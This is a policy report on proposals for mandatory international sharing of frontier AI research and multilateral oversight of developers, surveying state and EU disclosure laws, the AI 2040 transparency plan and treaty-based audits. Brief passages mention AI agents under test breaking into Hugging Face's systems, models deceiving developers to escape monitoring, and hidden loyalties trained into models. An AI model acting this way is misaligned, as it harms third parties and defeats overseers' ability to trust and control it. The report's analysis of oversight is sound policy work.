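# Mandatory international sharing of frontier AI research and multilateral oversight of developers

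## What frontier developers keep secret and what could be shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. They publish part of what they learn, and the part they keep secret has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Several proposals would reverse this through mandatory international sharing, a legal duty to disclose research outside the company and its home state, whether to a foreign government, an international body, or the public. They usually also include multilateral oversight, meaning supervision of developers by a body or arrangement accountable to several states. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Three American states and the European Union have recent disclosure laws, but these require much less than the proposals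 would.

A document that helps a regulator may help a competitor just as much. In testimony for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board argued to a subcommittee of the US Congress that the US government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies, and another in knowing what those companies are building. The witness said the two need not conflict. That is plausible when a government oversees companies in its own country, but much less obvious when the recipient is a foreign government or an international body, where a lot depends on exactly what is shared.

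### What a developer holds

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A rival who steals a copy gets the product of an entire training programme without doing the training, and can remove the safeguards. An overseer gains little from a copy, because the weights do not show how the company produced them, and finding out what the model can do requires tests that can also be run through supervised access. Even the AI Futures Project's proposal for total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier research public, keeps the weights secured. Some developers nevertheless release open-weight models, which anyone may download. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), these trail closed models by about four months, so keeping weights secret protects only a short lead.

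Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models, such as architectures and training recipes. They are probably the most valuable class of secret to a rival with its own computing power, because a method can still be used in new models after a stolen model is outdated. Google once published a method of this kind, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) credits the wide circulation of Google's paper with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. Regulators also have a reason to want access to such methods. The American laws apply to models above a fixed amount of training computation, so a developer whose recipe needs much less computation could build a dangerous model below that threshold, and a regulator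 who never sees recipes would find out late.

Developers have commercial reasons to keep secret the data they train models on and the records of where they got it and how they filtered it. Good data is expensive to license or produce, and a list of sources would save a competitor much of the search. Disclosure could also expose developers to copyright lawsuits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Overseers need the records to check whether the training data included the questions used to test a model, because a model trained on those questions can pass the test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap.

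Capability measurements record how well a model performs and how much computing power it took, including for models the company has not released. They do not reveal how to build the model, but a rival can use them to see what is achievable and how far behind it is, which helps it decide where to invest. They also give an overseer the most direct evidence of how fast the field is moving. Evaluation results, in the sense relevant to oversight, are the outcomes of tests for danger, such as whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. They have little commercial value, although an attacker could use them to find weak spots. Regulators depend on them heavily, but a score is of little use without the method behind it. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclose many evaluations but seldom give enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

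The two remaining classes are safety methods and incident reports. Safety methods are the techniques a company uses to prevent or contain harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or monitoring it while it works. Companies have the least commercial reason to keep these secret, because a competitor who copies them saves money and the public may well be better off. Incident reports describe what has gone wrong, and they are the only class that gives an overseer a record of failures outside testing. They contain few technical secrets, but they embarrass the company that files them.

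### Where safety and capability research overlap

This ranking suggests an obvious compromise in which companies must share safety research but may keep capability research secret, meaning work that makes systems more capable or less expensive. Anthropic adopted this division voluntarily. Albergotti reported that in early 2024 the company was still committed to publishing all of its safety research but withheld its capability findings for competitive reasons.

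Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more commercially valuable, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In this technique, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, then trains the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique in 2017 to address the safety problem of giving AI systems goals that nobody can write down precisely. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT, the product that began the commercial race.

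This method would have fallen under both a duty to share safety research and an exemption for capability research. The two kinds of work also overlap in current practice. Wan and colleagues ask companies both which abilities they aimed for and which safeguards they added in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data, because developers do both there, often with the same tools. Someone would therefore have to decide case by case what counts as safety research, and would have to see the capability research first to do so.

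### The decline in publication since ChatGPT

For about a decade before ChatGPT, technology companies hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Albergotti reports that the leading companies later began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google released little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced work, while Meta was still the exception.

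Counting papers doesn't show what companies withhold. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The share of papers with industry funding has fallen only 14% since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Companies still publish a great deal, but a Stanford policy manager told Albergotti that they leave out how the most advanced models work.

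For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose to the public about their flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers ask each company for a report, score it and give the company a chance to respond. For the December 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

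The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, while OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly serve businesses, and none of them builds frontier models. Releasing model weights doesn't guarantee a high score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both Chinese companies let anyone download their models.

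The 17-point drop somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to meet. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

A bigger limitation here is that the index measures openness in general, including water use and terms of service. Only seven indicators, three on training methods and four on basic facts about the model, come close to covering algorithmic secrets. Stanford CRFM reports that Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero on the four about the model. The models assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, are also several generations old. The index is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is low and unstable,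 but weaker evidence of how much research the companies hold back.

### What the law already requires

California was the first American state to compel disclosure from frontier developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All covered developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. Much of the required content is thin, such as the release date, languages and intended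 uses, but large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. The definition is narrow, since theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious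 incidents.

New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York requires faster incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

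The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and allowing the auditor to see unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The public and the state then receive a redacted report. Proposals for international inspections use much the same arrangement, but with foreign inspectors. Some developers already host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, but they do so by agreement and not because these laws require it.

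All three states let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers may also redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

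The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models or recall them start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the detail for frontier models is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission accepts adherence to the code as an adequate way to show compliance, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the report's contents as the model's characteristics, the assessment of systemic risks and the measures against them. Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious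 cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act itself requires developers to keep technical documentation of how they trained a model and to give it to the AI Office on request.

This European arrangement is the closest existing law comes to mandatory international sharing and oversight. An American company that sells in Europe must already provide documents to a foreign authority, the AI Office, which acts for 27 member states. But the duty applies only as a condition of selling in the European market, the documents are mostly about risk, and the AI Office has no mandate to pass them on to the US or Chinese government.

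The American laws provide less for sharing information abroad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so a Chinese developer with users in Chicago would have to report to Illinois. But the laws give foreign governments no right to receive these reports. California and Illinois allow officials to forward incident reports to their own legislature and governor, to the federal government and to state agencies. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", and the act does not require these to be American.

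The disclosure requirements cover developers' information unevenly. They cover incidents and risk assessments, at least in summary, and general descriptions of safety practice. The state laws require companies to describe how they protect model weights, but not to disclose the weights themselves, training recipes or data. Of these provisions, only the European documentation duty covers methods, and developers provide that information only on request and in confidence.

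The proposals for international sharing would fill that gap in different ways. The table groups them into broad families, though individual proposals vary within each. Existing law is at the top for comparison.

| Position | What developers would share | With whom | Under what compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports; in the EU, training documentation on request | The public, state agencies, the EU AI Office | Statute, with penalties |
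| Publishing nearly all frontier research | Algorithmic secrets, measurements, safety methods and evaluation results, but not weights | Everyone | Legal duty to publish |
| Confidential disclosure to international inspectors | Potentially every class, inside a secure site; only approved or redacted reports leave it | Inspectors who answer to several states | International agreement that obliges developers to admit them |
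| Joint projects and access rights | Research results and, in some designs, use of the finished models | Governments that have joined | Terms of membership |
| No compulsory sharing across borders | Whatever a company chooses to publish, plus what domestic law demands | The public and the home government | None across borders |

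## Publishing nearly all frontier research

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, which sets out what they think governments should do instead. It is also a year-by-year story, but they mean it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the goal as delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

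The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to stop AI systems from rapidly improving their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, listed its four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Each country would keep regulating its own companies, with no global regulator. Governments would see all the research first, then argue about particular practices and ban the ones they agreed were too dangerous. The authors estimate a 5 to 20% chance that anything like this happens.

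The second principle, total research transparency, would make companies publish nearly everything about how they build models, including algorithmic secrets, code, experiments and training runs still in progress. Model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information would stay secured. Customers' chatbot conversations would not become public.

### Two kinds of data centre

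The design separates the data centres where companies create models from those where customers use them. An inference data centre would run only finished, approved models. Anyone could send it any request, but only verified model answers could leave the building, which keeps the weights inside. A research and development (R&D) data centre would allow experiments and training runs. The authors consider this kind much more dangerous, because a company could use it to start the runaway improvement that the agreement is meant to prevent.

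Technology companies would still own and operate the R&D data centres, several of them side by side on each campus. The American and Chinese governments would place auditors and monitoring devices there to ensure that every company's machines logged their activity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes each country admitting the other's auditors, who check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

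The logs and files would go into three databases, which differ in who can read them:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works, some datasets and some training settings. No human may look inside it, and that includes the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought, which are the reasoning steps they write out before answering. Researchers inside the security boundary can read it directly. Everyone else has to request material from it.
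- The transparent public database is open to the whole world. It records everything that enters or leaves the R&D data centre, including what researchers do on the machines and what members of the public ask for.

If a university group heard that a company had found a cheaper way to train models, it could request the code or have an AI system inside the data centre read through the internal database and write a short report on that line of research. The code or report would also appear in the public database, so the company's competitors would have it too.

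Besides reading the published research, anyone could buy computing time inside an R&D data centre and work there with the same access as a company's own staff. They could experiment on partly trained versions of a model or track its error rate during training. A company with billions to spend would still run far more experiments than a university department.

Customers' privacy would depend on what they use AI for. Models that do AI research would have to run inside the R&D data centres under strict controls. Models that help build robots or chip factories, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in inference data centres that record their work. Guards would physically carry those records to the R&D sites for safety researchers to study. Most other uses, from chatbots to legal work, could run without a stored record, although only models behind the frontier would qualify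 for this protection in full.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, argues that the protection is weak because government monitors would have physical access to the traffic of nearly all AI systems, in an economy that by then runs on AI. It also cites the plan's limits on private use. Worldwide, computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps a record. The limit rises to 100 million H100s for use with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and 100 billion for use with no guarantee. The team behind the plan replied that it would still work if a much larger share were private. They said it would also work without its ban on new advanced open-weight models, which the essay also criticizes. Under the plan with that ban, companies would have to publish almost every method but could not publish the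 models those methods produce.

### The limit on outgoing data

An R&D data centre that answers requests from the public needs an outside connection, which a thief could use to steal the weights. The authors would therefore limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A megabyte holds about a million characters of plain text, more than most novels, so code and research reports could still be sent out easily. The authors expect almost all algorithms to become public immediately. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more, which would take far longer to send. It also notes that Anthropic already uses limits of this kind as part of its security.

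At a limit of one megabyte a second, a data centre can send out 86.4 gigabytes a day, or about 31.5 terabytes a year. A thief with the whole connection could take a one-terabyte file in less than 12 days and a 300-gigabyte file in three and a half. Astral Codex Ten's claim that stealing the weights over the network would take decades is true at this speed only if the weights are hundreds of terabytes, because 20 years of continuous transmission comes to about 630 terabytes.

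A thief would normally have only part of the connection, because the plan calls for a continuous auction of the outgoing capacity. Anyone who bought all of it for 12 days would attract attention, and would also publish the stolen file, because a copy of everything sent would go to a free public database. A more careful thief would hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking reports. If one byte in a hundred could carry hidden data, extracting a terabyte would take a little over three years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. If one byte in ten could, it would take less than four months.

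The limit therefore mainly gives other protections time to work, and is meant as only one layer of defence. Even staff could not open the database that holds the weights. Astral Codex Ten adds that guards would search people for storage devices on their way in and out, and that AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the models and alert human monitors to anything suspicious. The limit cannot apply to the link that carries finished models from the R&D data centres to the inference data centres, because the files are so large that the link has to be fast. That link would have to be secure without the limit.

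The winner of the auction pays for information that everyone else then gets free, so a company that wanted a competitor's recipe could wait for somebody else to buy it. This probably matters little for code and reports, which are small enough to be cheap. Raw experimental data is bulkier, and an academic group that needed a lot of it could be outbid.

### How much would leak under each option

The paper compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Filtered transparency confines the research to a secure site, where American and Chinese auditors can see it, and lets only approved or redacted reports out. A stricter option, which the paper calls algorithmic security, also keeps researchers and auditors on the site and cuts off their communication with the outside. The last option is a ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing power, which would leave nothing new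 to disclose.

| Option | Who could see the research | What could leave the R&D site | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly everything except weights, some data and some settings | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site | Approved reports, finished models on their way to inference data centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
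| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave | Finished models on their way to inference data centres | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, as there would be none | Nothing new | No estimate |

Only an estimated 67% would leak even when companies publish nearly everything, because some progress is hard to pass on. A researcher can explain a new architecture to a colleague over dinner, but can't share an enormous dataset, a large collection of training exercises, or software tuned to one company's hardware that way. The estimates therefore depend on how much progress can be passed on by explaining it, and on how much of that people would remember and take out of the company.

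No measurement supports either quantity. The paper describes both as very rough best guesses by people who are not security experts, and it invites experts to produce better ones. It also doesn't estimate how long the leaks would take. This is a serious gap, because a method that reaches a covert project (AI development hidden from the inspectors) after three years does much less damage than one that arrives in a week.

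The small difference between 67% and 47% matters a lot to the argument. If about two thirds of progress can spread, then on these estimates filtered transparency would still leak about 70% of that portion, because researchers take what they know home with them. Closing the site would protect few secrets and prevent the public from examining the work. If a security expert concluded that a well-run site would leak only 20%, filtered transparency would look much better. Algorithmic security keeps most secrets, but it would release so little information that everyone else would have to trust the auditors inside.

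The authors' preference also depends on judging bad regulation more dangerous than covert projects. A reader who fears covert projects more could accept all three estimates and still choose secrecy.

### Why the authors want everyone to see the research

Under Plan A, governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which architectures to allow, and whether to accept a developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use). Officials would need technical advice to make these decisions, but at present the only experts who know the latest results work for the companies the officials would be regulating.

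Officials could instead show the research in confidence to academics and rival companies. The authors think this would help, since a company has good reason to point out a competitor's recklessness. But the rivals would share an interest in light regulation of the industry, and the government would have to choose the right experts. The authors prefer publication mainly because it avoids this choice, lets anyone who finds a mistake in a safety case publish it, and gives officials a large body of independent analysis to draw on.

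*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. The method could be worth a lot of money, but developers test models before release, and those tests would mean little if a model could keep gaining abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. After the two presidents argue about it, both countries impose one.

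The essay welcomes the idea that the public should know how companies train AI, but objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such a dispute. The scenario also acknowledges a drawback in this episode, which is that any covert project would have received the same results and a ban would not take them back.

Another argument for publication is that it would increase the amount of safety research. Few of the people qualified to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have access to the newest models. The rest work at companies behind the frontier, at nonprofits, or in universities. Under the plan, they could buy computing time, experiment on the latest models and read the results of everyone else's experiments. This argument is fairly convincing because it depends only on outsiders finding the money, not on how governments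 or companies behave.

Publication would also make it harder to break the rules. A company that wanted to disguise a forbidden training run as a permitted one could learn what a small, overworked team of government auditors usually checks, but it could not predict what thousands of strangers, many with their own AI tools, would do with the same logs. This would deter cheating inside the declared data centres but would do nothing about a covert project, which would have no public logs to examine.

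The remaining arguments are about power. The authors fear that a few companies, or one government, will control the best AI systems. Customers may have access in normal times, but in a political crisis the owner could decide whom the systems obey. Published methods would help other companies and countries catch up, giving customers several suppliers to choose from. The authors add that companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves.

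A developer might also train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it favours the company or a government while appearing to serve its user. With every step of training on record, outsiders could compare what the company said about a model's values with what it did. Government auditors might miss a political bias because they were busy, or ignore it because they shared it. However, the proposed database would include some datasets that no human can open, and a developer could use training data to instil a loyalty. To find a loyalty that came from those datasets, outsiders would have to test the model's behaviour or rely on the official monitors. The proposal's claim that publication would all but eliminate this threat, unless Washington and Beijing conspired to keep secrets together, therefore goes too far.

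Publishing the research would also make governments easier to watch. When a company complains that a regulator is punishing it for political reasons, courts and voters usually cannot tell whether that is true. They would have a much better chance if they could see the research behind the regulator's decision.

### METR's experience with partial access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, provides some of the best evidence about what outsiders lose when companies control access. It spent several months on its Frontier Risk Report, which examines the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. A METR researcher who worked on the report described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence and supported total research transparency largely because of that experience.

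METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish, by showing that it was closely connected to the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions. The team therefore worked out its argument first and then wrote questions to fit. It could ask about dangers it already had in mind, for example whether any company used an architecture that lets a model reason in a form people cannot read. All four said they did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

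The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could decide what to redact. Settling the redactions took months, and until then only a very small group within METR could see and discuss all the material. In a related exercise, a single METR employee tested a company's defences from the inside and had to keep the work secret in meetings with a manager for three weeks. Once the redactions were complete, the team could talk to more of its peers, who raised a range of considerations that the small group had missed.

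This is one participant's account. It shows that secrecy made the work slower and narrower, but it does not identify any conclusion in the report that was wrong because of the restrictions. The endorsement is more credible coming from someone at METR, whose business is outside auditing, because total research transparency would make much of that work unnecessary.

The account supports compulsory access more clearly than it supports publication. METR depended on the companies' cooperation. An inspector with legal powers could ask open-ended questions, demand the original documents and refuse to let a communications department edit the answers, all without publishing anything. But the inspector could not discuss the findings with the whole field, and according to Planned Obsolescence, that kind of discussion improved METR's thinking. How much publication adds to inspection depends largely on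 how many important mistakes only a wide readership would catch.

The researcher does not expect governments to adopt the full proposal. It would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher predicts a more limited system based on outside auditors, and favours giving those auditors more access inside the companies.

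### Drawbacks the authors concede

The proposal accepts that covert projects would benefit from published methods. It argues that algorithms probably can't be kept from a determined state, so it aims to prevent dangerous methods from being discovered. The participating governments would steer companies towards larger training runs and other improvements that are hard to copy. But this safeguard would have to succeed every time, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

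Publishing the research makes the plan's fourth principle harder to meet. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed, the world should return roughly to where it had been before, and that the parties should destroy the data centres built in the meantime. Destroying them would remove the extra computing power but not ten years of published research, so any new race would start with more knowledge than the old one did.

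Having to publish every result could also discourage safety experiments that might make a company look bad, such as tests of whether its model lies or disobeys. The company may skip these experiments or run only those it expects to pass. The paper calls this safety theatre and concedes that filtered transparency would do better here, because only auditors and some other companies would see an embarrassing result.

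The design partly addresses this problem, since outsiders with the same access could run the tests the company avoided. This would work well for obvious questions that many people want answered, but less well for problems that only someone who works with the model every day would suspect. The company's employees would be best placed to have such suspicions, but they would know that following them up meant publishing whatever they found.

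The authors expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea. Companies whose main advantage is better algorithms would lose that advantage, and governments dislike giving a geopolitical rival information it could use against them. This opposition is a severe problem because the plan needs an American president to propose it.

### Publishing what an AI agent did

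A much narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and "radical transparency", including complete traces of what the models had done. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's work, which can include its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results.

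On 23 September, Delangue took the idea to the UN Security Council. He suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces to help the world understand and reduce new cybersecurity risks, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same meeting and called for international systems to report AI incidents. This was a more modest request because a company chooses how to describe an incident in its report, while a full trace lets others check that description.

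Delangue's reasoning is close to that of *AI 2040* on one point. He told the Council that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. But he wants much wider use of open-source AI, while the AI Futures Project would ban new open-weight models at the frontier. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that open-source AI had helped his team at Hugging Face fight off the attack, which helps explain his support for it.

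Traces show how an agent behaved but little about how its developer trained it, so a company could share them while keeping its architectures and training recipes secret. However, a competitor could use a strong model's written reasoning to train its own model. The trace of a successful break-in also shows others how to repeat it, and may contain the victim's passwords or private data. A law would have to specify which incidents trigger the duty to share, how long the victim has to repair its systems before the trace is shared, and whether the full record goes to the public or only to people who can be trusted with it.

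## Confidential disclosure to international inspectors

Some proposals would let inspectors read a developer's secrets but keep those secrets from competitors and the public. Their supporters agree that officials cannot regulate research they can't see, and that a company's own description of its models isn't enough. But whoever decides whether a training run is safe needs the training method and the test results, and a rival company does not. The public mainly needs to know what the inspectors concluded and whether anyone stopped them from reporting it.

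Filtered transparency, which uses closed research sites, is one design for confidential disclosure. Most of the others would send inspectors into companies as they now operate. All of these designs give up the thousands of outside readers who might catch a mistake in published research. But a covert project would learn much less than it would from publication, and developers would have less reason to oppose the rules.

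### How a treaty-based audit would work

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is a useful example because it combines elements that many proposals since 2023 share. Developers could train models above a certain size only if auditors found the risk acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

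The duties would begin when training passes a threshold of computing operations. This is an imperfect measure of danger, but regulators can detect computing power, count it and withhold it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, so a threshold of 10²¹ would cover many companies far from the frontier. The treaty leaves the figure to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes would have to revise the threshold as methods improve, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. Inspectors who could read training recipes would be well placed to advise the institutes on these revisions.

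A developer might not disclose a large training run, so cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. Governments would also trace chips through customs and financial records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods adds that international inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and check them for tampering.

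Once a model passes the threshold, its developer would have to let auditors test it. Existing audits vary widely in how much access they give. An auditor with black-box access types requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal calculations, or retrain it to find out which abilities its safeguards hide. The treaty would require public bodies to carry out some tests with at least partial white-box access. They would test during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so that a company could not finish a dangerous model and use it internally before anyone outside had tested it.

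Accredited private firms could audit the developer itself. A security audit would check how well it protects its weights, source code and training data. A governance audit would resemble nuclear inspectors' assessments of a plant's safety culture. Those inspectors read procedures, interview staff about the risks and look at how the organisation spends its resources. Auditors could do much of this without access to training recipes.

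The inspectors would then have to decide whether the model meets the treaty's standard, under which an institute should be convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The institute may demand a safety case showing that the risk is below a stated number. The US nuclear regulator's target, for example, is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

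Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomized trial of whether people without training get further with the model's help. Others would make the developer prove that the model is safe, although they admit that nobody can yet do this fully. Inconclusive evidence would stop a project if the developer had to prove safety, but not if inspectors had to prove danger. The treaty leans towards requiring the developer to prove safety.

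Scholefield and colleagues don't specify who would read the finding or what the public would see. One model is the Illinois law, which combines a confidential audit with a redacted public report. To be of much use, such a report would have to state how much access the inspectors had and what kinds of material they did not see. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a clean result was due to a shallow inspection.

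The last step is to pause development. The paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to do this, but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to each member state, so an American developer would stop only if the US government ordered it to. Other members could refer the matter to a higher body, as the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, can report a state to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so this remedy is weakest against the two countries with the leading developers.

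An institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to accept its results. This could work between allies, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American institute's results on an American model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce such suspicion.

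In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), holds that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. The audit would show each state that the other was keeping to the limits, whereas under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty it decides whether a project has to stop. Inspectors can check a fixed limit more easily than they can judge whether a risk is acceptable, so a treaty built on restraint would probably need to expose fewer secrets, but the two governments would have to agree on the limits in advance.

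### How chemical and nuclear inspectors protect business secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, subjects private companies to inspection by the international Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so its drafters had to deal with trade secrets. Its confidentiality annex allows inspectors to ask only for the minimum information they need. The OPCW grades documents by sensitivity and shows staff only what their work requires. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and states can reject individual inspectors in advance.

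The convention also lets one member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another. Under the treaty's "managed access" rules, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these protections have been tested only in practice exercises.

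A company has little recourse if OPCW staff leak its secrets. The OPCW can discipline the employee responsible and, in a serious case, lift that person's immunity from prosecution. A commission can hear disputes with member states. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex exempts the organisation from liability for its staff's breaches, and an AI company with training methods worth billions would surely ask for stronger protection.

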